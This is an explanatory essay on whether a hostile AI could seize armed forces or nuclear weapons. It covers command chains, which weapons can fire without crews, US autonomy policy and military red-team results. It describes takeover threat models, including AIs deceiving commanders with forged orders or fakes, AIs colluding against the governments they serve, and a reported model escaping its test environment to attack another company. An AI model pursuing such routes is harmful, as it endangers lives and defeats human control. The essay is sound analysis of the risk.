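# Could a hostile AI take control of existing armed forces and nuclear weapons?

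## What would it mean for an AI to capture armed forces?

Armed forces act on orders. Their command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry orders to them and bring reports back. *Command and Control*, a glossary page from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces the US government's standard definition, in which a properly designated commander has authority over assigned forces and directs them through personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, from the US Air Force's Air University, defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions and control as the communication that conveys the commander's decisions to the forces.

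An AI would capture an armed force by gaining the ability to make it act on the AI's orders. A hostile AI is one that acts against the people entitled to direct it, either from aims of its own or because someone has subverted it. Writers on AI risk have long worried that such a system could overpower humanity. Since software has no army of its own, they usually suggest that it could take someone else's. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), for example, Holden Karnofsky notes that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies and operate military equipment remotely. How hard it would be to capture a force depends on what has to happen between an order being given and a weapon being used.

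### One order, from the president to the aircraft

At 3:38 pm Washington time on 27 February 2026, US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the Middle East, received President Trump's final order to attack Iran: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Trump was on Air Force One, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026). AL-Monitor's *No aborts. Good luck* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, passed the order on. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the next steps in a briefing covered by Reuters' *Top U.S. general outlines initial timeline* (2026). Air-defence batteries checked their systems, pilots rehearsed one last time, crews loaded the final weapons and two carrier groups moved towards their launching points. More than 100 aircraft took off at 1:15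 the next morning, about nine and a half hours after the order.

Trump's nine words could start all this only because he had genuine authority and the people below him knew it. US service members must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority", in the words of General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes. They have no duty to obey an order from any other source. Trump's order also needed a working communications link from the president in the air to the defence secretary, then to Central Command, then to ships and airfields.

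It also needed willing people. Crews had to load the bombs and pilots had to fly them, and any of them could have refused or asked for the order to be repeated. The machines also had to be fuelled, armed and within reach of a target, so the carriers had to sail into range first.

An intruder who wanted those aircraft to bomb something else would have to supply all of this, or find a weapon that needs less of it. A drone that picks its own targets can fire without a willing person, though today someone usually has to launch it.

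### Capture, disabling, deception and dependence

An AI could do great damage to a military without capturing any of it. Karnofsky imagines AIs infiltrating the world's computers until they can "disable or control most others' equipment", but disabling equipment is very different from controlling it. A force can also end up serving an AI's purposes because the AI has fooled the force's commanders, or because the force's owners have given the AI control.

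An AI would capture a squadron of armed drones if it broke into their control station and sent them against targets of its own choosing. The drones would work as well as before, but they would follow the AI's orders. Deceiving a crew with a forged order would also count as capture, though it might last only until someone called the real headquarters.

The war with Iran is a real example of disabling. Before the attack began, US Cyber Command and US Space Command worked to blind Iran and disrupt its communications. This did not let the United States fire Iranian missiles at targets of its choosing, and it did not stop Iran from using its own weapons. Reuters reported that, 57 hours into the attack, US batteries and destroyers were intercepting hundreds of missiles, and one-way attack drones were still a persistent threat.

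An AI that deceives commanders could leave the chain of command intact while corrupting what its members believe. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of senior leaders speaking in a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the signs that strategic warning depends on. A commander who believes such a recording may then give a valid order, which the crews who receive it have every reason to obey.

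An AI could gain control of armed forces through dependence, without breaking into any system. A defence ministry whose staff cannot keep pace with an enemy's drone swarms might put an AI in charge of air defence. If the AI did well, after some years nobody in the ministry might be able to run the defences by hand. The ministry would have given the AI control willingly, and would learn how much it had given only when it tried to take it back.

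Success at one of these carries over only partly to the others. Disabling a force is generally the easiest, because breaking any one of the things an order needs will stop it, while capture requires all of them. Some ways of disabling a force also make it harder to capture. An attacker who jams a radio link, for example, can't use that link to send a false order. Deception might move a whole army where an intrusion would move a few drones, but the commander still writes the order, and may wait, check, or do something the deceiver didn't want. Dependence gives an AI lasting control, but only over what people have delegated to it. An AI in charge of supply schedules could disable a tank brigade by leaving it without fuel and still have no way to tell it where to drive.

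### An AI outside, an AI inside, and a person with an AI

Much also depends on where the attacker starts, because an AI outside the network has to break in. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment that supposedly had no internet access and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have learned of its model's part in the attack only several days after Hugging Face reported it. The incident shows that an AI can break into a stranger's computers. But a missile battery is far harder to break into than a start-up that does its business on the internet, and an AI that got into a military's systems would still lack authority and crews.

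An AI that a military already uses does not need to break into its systems. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, describes a Pentagon (the US defence department) that is rapidly spreading AI through its forces, and cites the launch of its GenAI.mil platform as a sign of momentum. An AI deployed this way may have access, data and its users' trust from the first day. It is limited by the scope of its job. A model that summarises reports can mislead the officer who reads its summaries, but it is far from being able to aim a weapon.

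A person using an AI can contribute things that software lacks, such as a badge, perhaps a rank, and hands to carry a storage device past a guard. The AI may be entirely obedient to that person, in which case a search for signs of AI rebellion would find nothing. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, describes a very large-scale version of this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If a company trained its AI to follow the chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command, and the police and the army came to rely on that AI, the government would in effect have a staff of double agents.

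### Capture as a route to power

Capturing weapons is only one way an AI might gain hard power, the ability to compel by force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) describes three. The AI could take existing weapons, most plausibly drones and other systems that a military has built and put under AI control. It could build its own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading enough people to make them. Or it could get militaries to stand down, by threatening or cajoling the leaders who give the orders, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that resistance looks too risky.

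Capturing existing forces covers taking the arsenal, using seized nuclear weapons as a threat, and deceiving leaders who can order a halt. The last two are part of the stand-down route. New factories raise separate problems with materials and manufacturing.

Steckler, who once commanded an attack helicopter company, thinks an AI is unlikely to take over a military, mainly because most equipment needs crews and isn't connected to the internet, and because armed forces change slowly. Steckler grants that an AI could overcome any single obstacle, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them, and that its chances shrink with each one.

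Cotra, by contrast, expects every military to eventually become "wholly dependent on AI", because each country will need AI to protect itself against everyone else's AI-run forces. The systems in charge, trained in broadly similar ways, might even cooperate across borders against the governments they serve. By then, one widely used model could be a single point of failure, meaning that compromising it would be enough to compromise the whole system.

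The two positions differ on whether an AI would have to overcome the obstacles one at a time. If militaries do hand over their operations, the AI gains access, authority and a ready force together, which leaves few separate probabilities to multiply. Steckler replies that the handover itself is the improbable step. In both accounts, capture depends heavily on what people choose to delegate and much less on an AI's skill at breaking into systems.

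### Air gaps and the human in the loop

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet or other outside networks. The glossary of the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (2015) specifies that data may still cross the gap manually, under human control, as when someone carries in a software update. An air gap is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI outside the network, a lesser one to a person with a pass, and no obstacle to a model that staff have already installed on the protected side.

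Human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons explains that the Pentagon applies the term to the choice of target. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself after launch can still qualify, since a person chose its target. With a human on the loop, the weapon may choose targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. US policy does not forbid this last arrangement. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgement in deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

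A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to abandon the "loop" vocabulary because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. A greater problem for the question of capture is that some weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, can already operate fully autonomously and are kept semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. An intruder would have no reason to follow that doctrine or policy, so a human in the loop guards against capture only where the machine cannot act without that person. The question is becoming more pressing because the Pentagon is working to near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

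### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear weapons have their own command system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions and have them carried out under any circumstances. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and radars then track the missile. Command posts in the Pentagon, in Nebraska and aboard aircraft connect the president with the silos, bombers and submarines by land line, satellite and radio. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. Together they must meet two requirements that are in tension: a president's launch order must always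 get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in his talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* that launching weapons is a small part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also covers watching for threats, planning, advising decision-makers, and keeping the forces trained and maintained. An AI "in NC3" might therefore be sorting radar data, with no access to weapons.

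NC3 is the means of using nuclear weapons. The authority to use them is separate, and in the United States it belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would confer with military leaders, choose a plan, prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes carried on a card, and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would prepare the weapons. Military leaders may advise the president and question whether an order is legal, but he does not need their agreement or that of Congress. An intruder who took over a warning satellite would therefore control part of NC3 but have no authority to use nuclear weapons. An impostor with the president's codes would appear to have that authority, but would still need the working parts of NC3 and many people to carry out an order.

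The five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. They have not agreed on how AI may be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Specialists also describe the current situation differently. Reiner says that the United States has used AI in NC3 before and that Strategic Command plans to use it to improve decision-making. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3, but that its spread through neighbouring systems was all but certain. They may differ partly because they draw the boundary of NC3 in different places. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of ordinary military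 networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect with it. An AI could therefore influence a nuclear decision without anyone having decided to give it that role.

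## How much of a modern arsenal can fire without human crews?

Weapons need people to do physical work: fueling, loading, arming (removing whatever keeps the weapon from going off by accident), aiming, launching or firing, and reloading. Software can take over some of these jobs on some weapons. For example, it can aim a gun that has motors, but it can't carry a shell from a truck to the breech.

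If an AI took control of a weapon's software, what it could do would therefore depend on how much of this work people had already done. A missile in a launch tube may need only an electrical signal to fire, but the same missile in a depot first needs a crane, a truck and several soldiers. (Some nuclear missiles also stand ready in their silos, but a separate system of crews and codes guards them.) A captured weapon can fire only the shots already loaded, and is then useless until people reload it.

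### Rifles, tanks and fighters

An ordinary rifle has no software, and a soldier has to carry, load, aim and fire it, so an intruder on a network cannot make it shoot.

A tank's fire-control computer calculates where to point the gun, but in the American M1 Abrams one of the four crew members loads every shell by hand. An intruder who controlled the computer could fire at most the one round already loaded, and probably not even that, because the crew have their own safety controls. Some tanks load their guns automatically. The Russian T-72 does so from a carousel of 22 rounds, so in principle it could fire several times without anyone touching the ammunition. It would still need a crew to start and drive it, unless someone had rebuilt it for remote control.

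A modern fighter depends on software far more than a tank does, since computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. But ground crews still have to fuel it, load the missiles and remove the safety pins, and a pilot has to take off and arm the weapons. An AI that took over the software could not make a parked fighter shoot. It might be able to crash one in flight, which would disable the aircraft without capturing it.

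### Guns and missiles with an automatic mode

Some defensive weapons are much closer to firing by themselves. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last two miles in about ten seconds, which leaves an officer little time to approve each shot. Navies and armies have therefore long had weapons with an automatic mode. Once someone switches it on, the weapon searches for incoming threats, chooses among them and opens fire.

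The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, is the standard example of a close-in gun. An intruder who took control of its software could fire it, provided that sailors had loaded it and nobody was using the hold-fire control. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire, after which sailors have to refill it. The gun is effective only to about a mile.

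A Patriot battery, which defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles, has a longer reach. Each launcher holds between four and 16 interceptors, depending on the type. Soldiers have to drive the battery into position, load it, keep its generators fuelled and bring the launchers to readiness. After that, if automatic mode is on, software can fire every interceptor in the launchers, but soldiers then have to reload them with a crane. The interceptors are built to hit targets in the air, so a captured battery would be of little use for attacking a city or holding ground, but it could kill aircrew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 by mistake, killing three people.

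A destroyer carries the largest stock of loaded weapons in this group. American destroyers have up to 96 launch tubes, which can hold cruise missiles for striking land targets as well as interceptors. Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radars to its missiles, also has an automatic mode. In principle, an intruder could fire dozens of missiles before the ship had to return to port, where crews normally reload the tubes by crane. But about 300 people live on board. They run the engines and the electrical supply, can block launches with a keyed switch, and would notice a missile leaving the deck, so an intruder would probably have to fire within minutes. A single shot can still do terrible harm. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on it, although in that case the crew decided to fire.

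In automatic mode, the weapon also fires only at targets that meet conditions the crew set in advance, typically that the target is fast, close and heading towards them. To make the weapon attack something else, an intruder would have to change those conditions or feed the system false information about what is approaching.

### Drones

A remotely piloted drone is easier to take over in the air than on the ground. Crews have to fuel an MQ-9 Reaper, fit its missiles and prepare it for take-off. Once it is flying, the pilot steers and fires over a radio or satellite link, so anyone with full control of that link could also fire. A Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles and fly for most of a day before it has to land for people to service it.

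First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching through the drone's camera. Steckler notes that someone must switch each one on by hand before it can fly, and that crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. A hostile AI that stole control of the software could not launch FPV drones stored in a crate without their batteries, and taking over one already in flight would give it a single explosion.

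Loitering munitions fly around until they find a target and then crash into it, so each can also be used only once. Some have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, circles over an area and dives on any air-defence radar that someone switches on there. It launches from a sealed canister on a truck, so a crew can load it long before launch.

Many newer drones have terminal autonomy. The pilot picks a target, and the drone's software steers the last part of the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone that may have been more autonomous than this killed three Ukrainian civilians. It used a widely available Nvidia chip and was built to recognise propane tanks and crash into them. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous,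 because people had chosen gas tanks as its target, selected the service station and fired the drone towards it.

A drone's vulnerability to capture depends less on whether it is classed as autonomous than on whether anyone can still give it orders. If a drone no longer accepts radio commands, nobody can redirect it in flight, including its owners. An intruder would have to reprogram its targeting before launch. More autonomy can therefore make a drone harder to take over in the air but more useful to someone who has altered its software on the ground.

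An intruder who took control of uncrewed wingmen, jet drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, would get a few missiles per flight. These drones need ground crews much as fighters do, but have no pilot on board to resist. The American XQ-58A Valkyrie was still in development, according to a survey of public information from 2019 to 2024 in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025).

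A few systems can already launch with nobody beside them. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks. President Zelensky put the number of drones at 117. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out, with their pilots far away. Before the attack, people had built the cabins, armed the drones and arranged for drivers to take them close to the bases. An intruder who had taken over the remote controls at the right moment could have used the drones for a single attack.

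Some uncrewed ships can also fire missiles. In 2021 the Pentagon released video of the Ranger, an experimental uncrewed ship, firing a large SM-6 missile. Such a ship can be hours or days away from anyone who could board and disable it. Armed ground robots, such as Russia's Uran-9, can also fire by remote control until they run out of ammunition, though they generally operate near the soldiers who refuel and reload them.

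### Steckler's inventory

Most military equipment still needs people to operate it. Steckler cites the US military, which has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. Its equipment includes thousands of fighters and bombers, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, tens of thousands of tactical vehicles and millions of small arms. People operate this equipment, and the military generally keeps it under physical guard and off the internet.

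Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders and was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler judged that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. If that is right, capturing the equipment would have been even harder, since breaking equipment is usually easier than using it.

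Steckler's inventory is good evidence against the idea that an AI could take over a whole military at once. It is weaker evidence about how much damage a partial capture could do, because it counts everything a military owns, while an attacker would look for the few weapons that are loaded and automatic at a given moment, such as the missiles in a destroyer's launch tubes. But the military could still use every tank the AI couldn't capture, so an AI that seized a few hundred drones would then have to face nearly everything in the inventory.

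Steckler also argues that an AI could take over the arsenal only if the military first replaced much of it with technologies that "remain theoretical". Replacement is slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. But "theoretical" is too strong. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 19 uncrewed or AI-enabled vehicles and weapons, not counting command software, and mark ten as deployed by 2024. The ten include the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that is widespread in Ukraine and reportedly has AI targeting, and Turkey's Kargu.

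The other nine were in development or had only been through demonstrations. They included an American robotic combat vehicle, a large American submarine drone, and the two Chinese vehicles on the list, a drone carrier and a patrol ship. So Steckler's point holds well for heavy equipment but badly for cheap one-way drones. This may be because armies treat one-way drones more like ammunition than like tanks, using them up and buying newer ones within months.

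Ukraine's government said the country made more than 2 million cheap drones in 2024, and in late 2025 the Pentagon set out to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. These totals don't show how many drones an intruder could use, since many have already exploded and most of the others are in boxes. There seems to be no reliable public count, for Ukraine, the United States or China, of how many drones have terminal autonomy or how many can launch without a crew. The number that can launch without a crew is probably a small fraction of the total, and it would be a better measure of how much an intruder could capture.

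The share of weapons that can fire without human crews could grow. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Under the same plan, the armed services must set up career fields for robotics, so the planners evidently expect uncrewed weapons to still need many people.

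### What US policy requires

American policy does not always require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lets a commander exercise that judgment before the weapon picks its own targets. The appropriate level can vary from one weapon to another. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper as saying that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level".

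The directive does put autonomous weapons through an extra review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will stop or ask an operator if it can't. Operators must have clear procedures for switching it off. The requirement that bears most directly on capture is that the design include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties interfering" with the weapon could cause.

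The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon from the senior review, including those that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they aim at objects rather than people. The Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis fit this description in their automatic modes, so some of the weapons that software can most easily fire do not need the senior review, though they still go through ordinary testing. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

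The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Because this definition depends on intention, the weapons that Just Security describes, which only doctrine and policy keep from full autonomy, can count as semi-autonomous. The need for someone to fit a battery or load a shell is a firmer obstacle to an intruder than the owners' intentions, because it applies no matter who gives the orders.

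These rules may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft would keep that flexible wording and would not require a person to approve every shot.

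Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's findings on the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons that recognise targets. Officials said the projects did not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines.

The table below assumes that an intruder has full control of a weapon's software and no help from anyone near it.

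| Weapon | What people have to do | What capture would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Everything | Nothing |
| Tank | Fuel, drive, arm and fire; in many types, load each round | At most the round already in the gun; possibly more from a self-loading tank |
| Crewed fighter | Fuel, arm, take off, fly and fire | No shots; perhaps a crash |
| Destroyer with Aegis | Run the ship, permit launches, reload in port | Every missile in its launch tubes, if the crew don't block the launches |
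| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Load and switch on | About 20 seconds of fire at nearby targets |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Position, fuel, load and make ready | Four to 16 interceptors per launcher, for use against aircraft and missiles |
| Remotely piloted drone | Fuel, arm and prepare for take-off | Up to eight missiles, if it is already flying |
| FPV drone | Fit the explosive, switch on | One explosion, if it is already on |
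| Loitering munition | Load onto a catapult or into a canister | One explosion each |
| Uncrewed wingman | Fuel, arm and prepare for take-off | A few missiles per flight |
| Boxed drones, uncrewed armed ships | Load and put in place beforehand | Every weapon on board, until people reload |

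## How well have military systems resisted test attacks?

An intruder would have to get into the software that controls these weapons before it could fire any of them. The best public evidence on how hard that is comes from red teams, testers who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. American red teams have attacked the Pentagon's networks since the 1990s and, more recently, its weapons. They got in easily for most of that time but have lately found it harder, though they work under limits that a real attacker would ignore. There seems to be no published test in which a red team fired someone else's weapon.

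### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, 25 members of a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, attacked the Pentagon's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts that the agency's lawyers let them use only equipment and software that anyone could buy. But they had three and a half months to study the networks beforehand, and almost nobody outside the team knew that an exercise was under way.

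On the first day, the team got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but it was over in four days. Many computers had no password, and others had passwords like "12345". Two NSA employees found more passwords by searching rubbish bins. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until a team member phoned, claimed to be from the IT department, and got the password.

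In most systems the red team just left a marker to show it had been there. In others it deleted files, cut off phone lines and altered messages in transit. It also intercepted an email in which an officer told his commander, "I don't trust my command-control". According to Kaplan, the only person in the department who responded effectively was a technical officer in a Marine unit in the Pacific, who saw his server behaving oddly and took it offline.

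The altered messages came closest to capture, because someone who can rewrite the messages between headquarters can try to forge an order. The published accounts describe disabling and deception, but they don't describe the team moving a unit or launching anything.

The team did not attack the power grid, although people often say it did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* labels that phase "simulated". Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the defence establishment's entire network, but the briefing mentions only intrusions into "many computer systems". The team may have held back, since its targeting officer said it had used only about 30 percent of what it could have (Martelle 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). Much of the record is still secret.

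A real attack soon confirmed the main finding. In February 1998 intruders used a well-known software flaw to enter Pentagon computers across the country and collect passwords. The United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials could not rule out a coordinated attack by another state. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-old boys in California. They did no serious damage and stayed on unclassified networks, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the military's transport, finance and supply systems depended on those networks.

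### The Defense Science Board's warning

Red teams were still winning 15 years later. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the defence secretary, spent 18 months on the problem and heard more than 50 briefings. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), says that small red teams, working for a short time with tools from the internet, could badly disrupt troops in exercises. The disruption was typically so great that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack so that the troops could train.

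The board also warned that in a war with an equal opponent, American guns, missiles and bombs might not fire, or "may be directed against our own troops". The second would be capture, but the board was describing what could happen in a future war and cited no test in which it had happened.

Its most useful contribution was probably the board's six-tier ranking of attackers. Attackers in the bottom two tiers use known flaws. Those in the middle two have the skill and money to discover new ones. The top two consist of a few states, such as the United States, China and Russia, which can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with parts before delivery.

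The red teams had been winning with the methods of the bottom tiers of attackers. The board thought that good defences could stop attackers at that level, but that nobody could reliably keep out the top tiers. It therefore suggested protecting a small part of the force, such as 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, to the highest standard and keeping it separate from everything else.

### Tests on weapons, 2012 to 2017

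These exercises mostly tested networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at the weapons themselves. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports of tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing had "mission-critical" flaws, which could stop the weapon from doing its job.

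A team of two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, which let it watch their screens live and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data. These attacks needed little skill. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software whose default passwords nobody had changed, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In some tests, scanning a system, one of the first things an attacker would do, caused parts of it to shut down.

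Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another was missed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. When testers forced one system to reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed for no clear reason. Another system's alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but the operators had not read the logs.

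Programmes did not always fix the flaws that tests found. In one programme, the contractor had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier test, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said that they had found a solution but that it had not been put in place because of an error by the contractor.

Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Testers and NSA officials replied that an enemy would not face the same limits of time and money, and that the extra help let a short test imitate a more capable attacker. The Defense Science Board had reported "staggering losses" of weapon design information from the Pentagon and its contractors,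 which supports this reply because at least some enemies would also start with inside knowledge.

The tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers looked for the easiest way in, so they did not find all the others. One team could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon relied on it, and another could not attack through classified networks. The tests in GAO's review also did not cover counterfeit parts.

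The results may also overstate the danger. The weapons were still in development, and their makers could fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some of the attackers also started very close to their target. GAO distinguishes insiders, who have a password and physical access, from "near-siders", who have physical access but no password, such as visitors touring a ship. One system in the review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. An AI attacking that system from outside would probably have needed help from one of them.

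It is also unclear what the testers controlled. GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons, and its definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites as well as ships and aircraft, so "full control" could mean control of a satellite's ground station rather than a missile launcher. Even testers who controlled a launcher's computers might still have needed someone to load the missiles or turn a key. GAO does not report that any team fired a weapon. The tests are strong evidence that attackers could have disabled many new American weapons or fed false data to their crews, but much weaker evidence that attackers could have used the weapons themselves.

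GAO followed up in March 2021 and found that the Pentagon was testing more and had easier access to experts. But the contracts for three of the five programmes it examined originally contained no cybersecurity requirements.

### The F-15's data system

In August 2019 the US Air Force let seven vetted hackers attack a real component of the F-15, a fighter in service. The component, called the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, collects video and sensor data during flight. The Washington Post reported that the hackers worked in a Las Vegas hotel during the DEF CON hacker conference. They had physical access to the device and could take it apart.

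The hackers found flaws that could have let them shut down the F-15's download station. The same group had tested the system the previous November without physical access, and the Air Force had since tried and failed to fix some of the flaws. An attacker who shut the station down in a war might deprive the pilot or the planners of useful information. But the hackers had no aircraft to work on, and they did not show that anyone could get from the download station to the flight controls or the missiles. To capture an F-15, an intruder would have to reach the flight controls and then overcome the pilot.

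### More recent results

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), supported more than 70 cyber assessments in the year to September 2025. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E observed that red teams are "finding it harder to gain and retain access". It also judged whether 12 systems would survive attack. Half passed, compared with 30 percent over the previous nine years. Of the other six, four failed and two passed in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

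This is an improvement, but its size is hard to judge because twelve is a small sample, the systems differ from year to year, and the verdict covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking. The office's report for fiscal 2018 had also found that red teams were having more difficulty, but it added that defenders were not improving faster than their adversaries, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

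Some of the red teams' difficulty in breaking in may come from their own shortages rather than from better defences. DOT&E asked for more resources for red teams in the same sentence as its encouraging finding. It had already said in its fiscal 2022 report that a lack of people and money limited how well they could imitate a hostile state.

Commanders also restrict what red teams may do. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E found that exercise leaders seldom let troops experience the effects of a realistic cyberattack. In fiscal 2025, they were still wary of anything that might disrupt training, but they did allow controlled attacks with minor effects. Their caution is understandable, because troops learn very little from an exercise that ends early. But these limits mean that nobody knows quite how far a successful intruder could have gone.

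According to DOT&E, fairly simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal 2023, so an attacker may not always need an internet connection. In fiscal 2025, special teams carried out nine tests of physical security and found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder reach the computers inside. Other red teams kept up their attacks for long periods and used access gained in one part of the world to reach targets in another. DOT&E also warned that putting many missions on shared cloud services concentrates the risks, so the cloud could become a single point of failure.

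Some systems are now tested while they are still being developed. The Pentagon's Joint Fires Network, for example, will pass targeting information between the services, which would make it an attractive target for anyone hoping to misdirect weapons. DOT&E wrote six reports on it in fiscal 2025, so its developers could start fixing problems before the network was finished. The details are secret, as are most results for individual weapons. DOT&E's findings on the F-22 fighter's cyber defences are also in a classified report.

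### Fewer people to check the weapons

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said much of its work was redundant and the changes would save $300 million a year.

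The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cuts caused only part of this drop, because the Pentagon had also cancelled or merged some programmes and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. But GAO concluded that the loss of staff would "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The remaining officials said that they each had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented problems were now more likely to reach troops.

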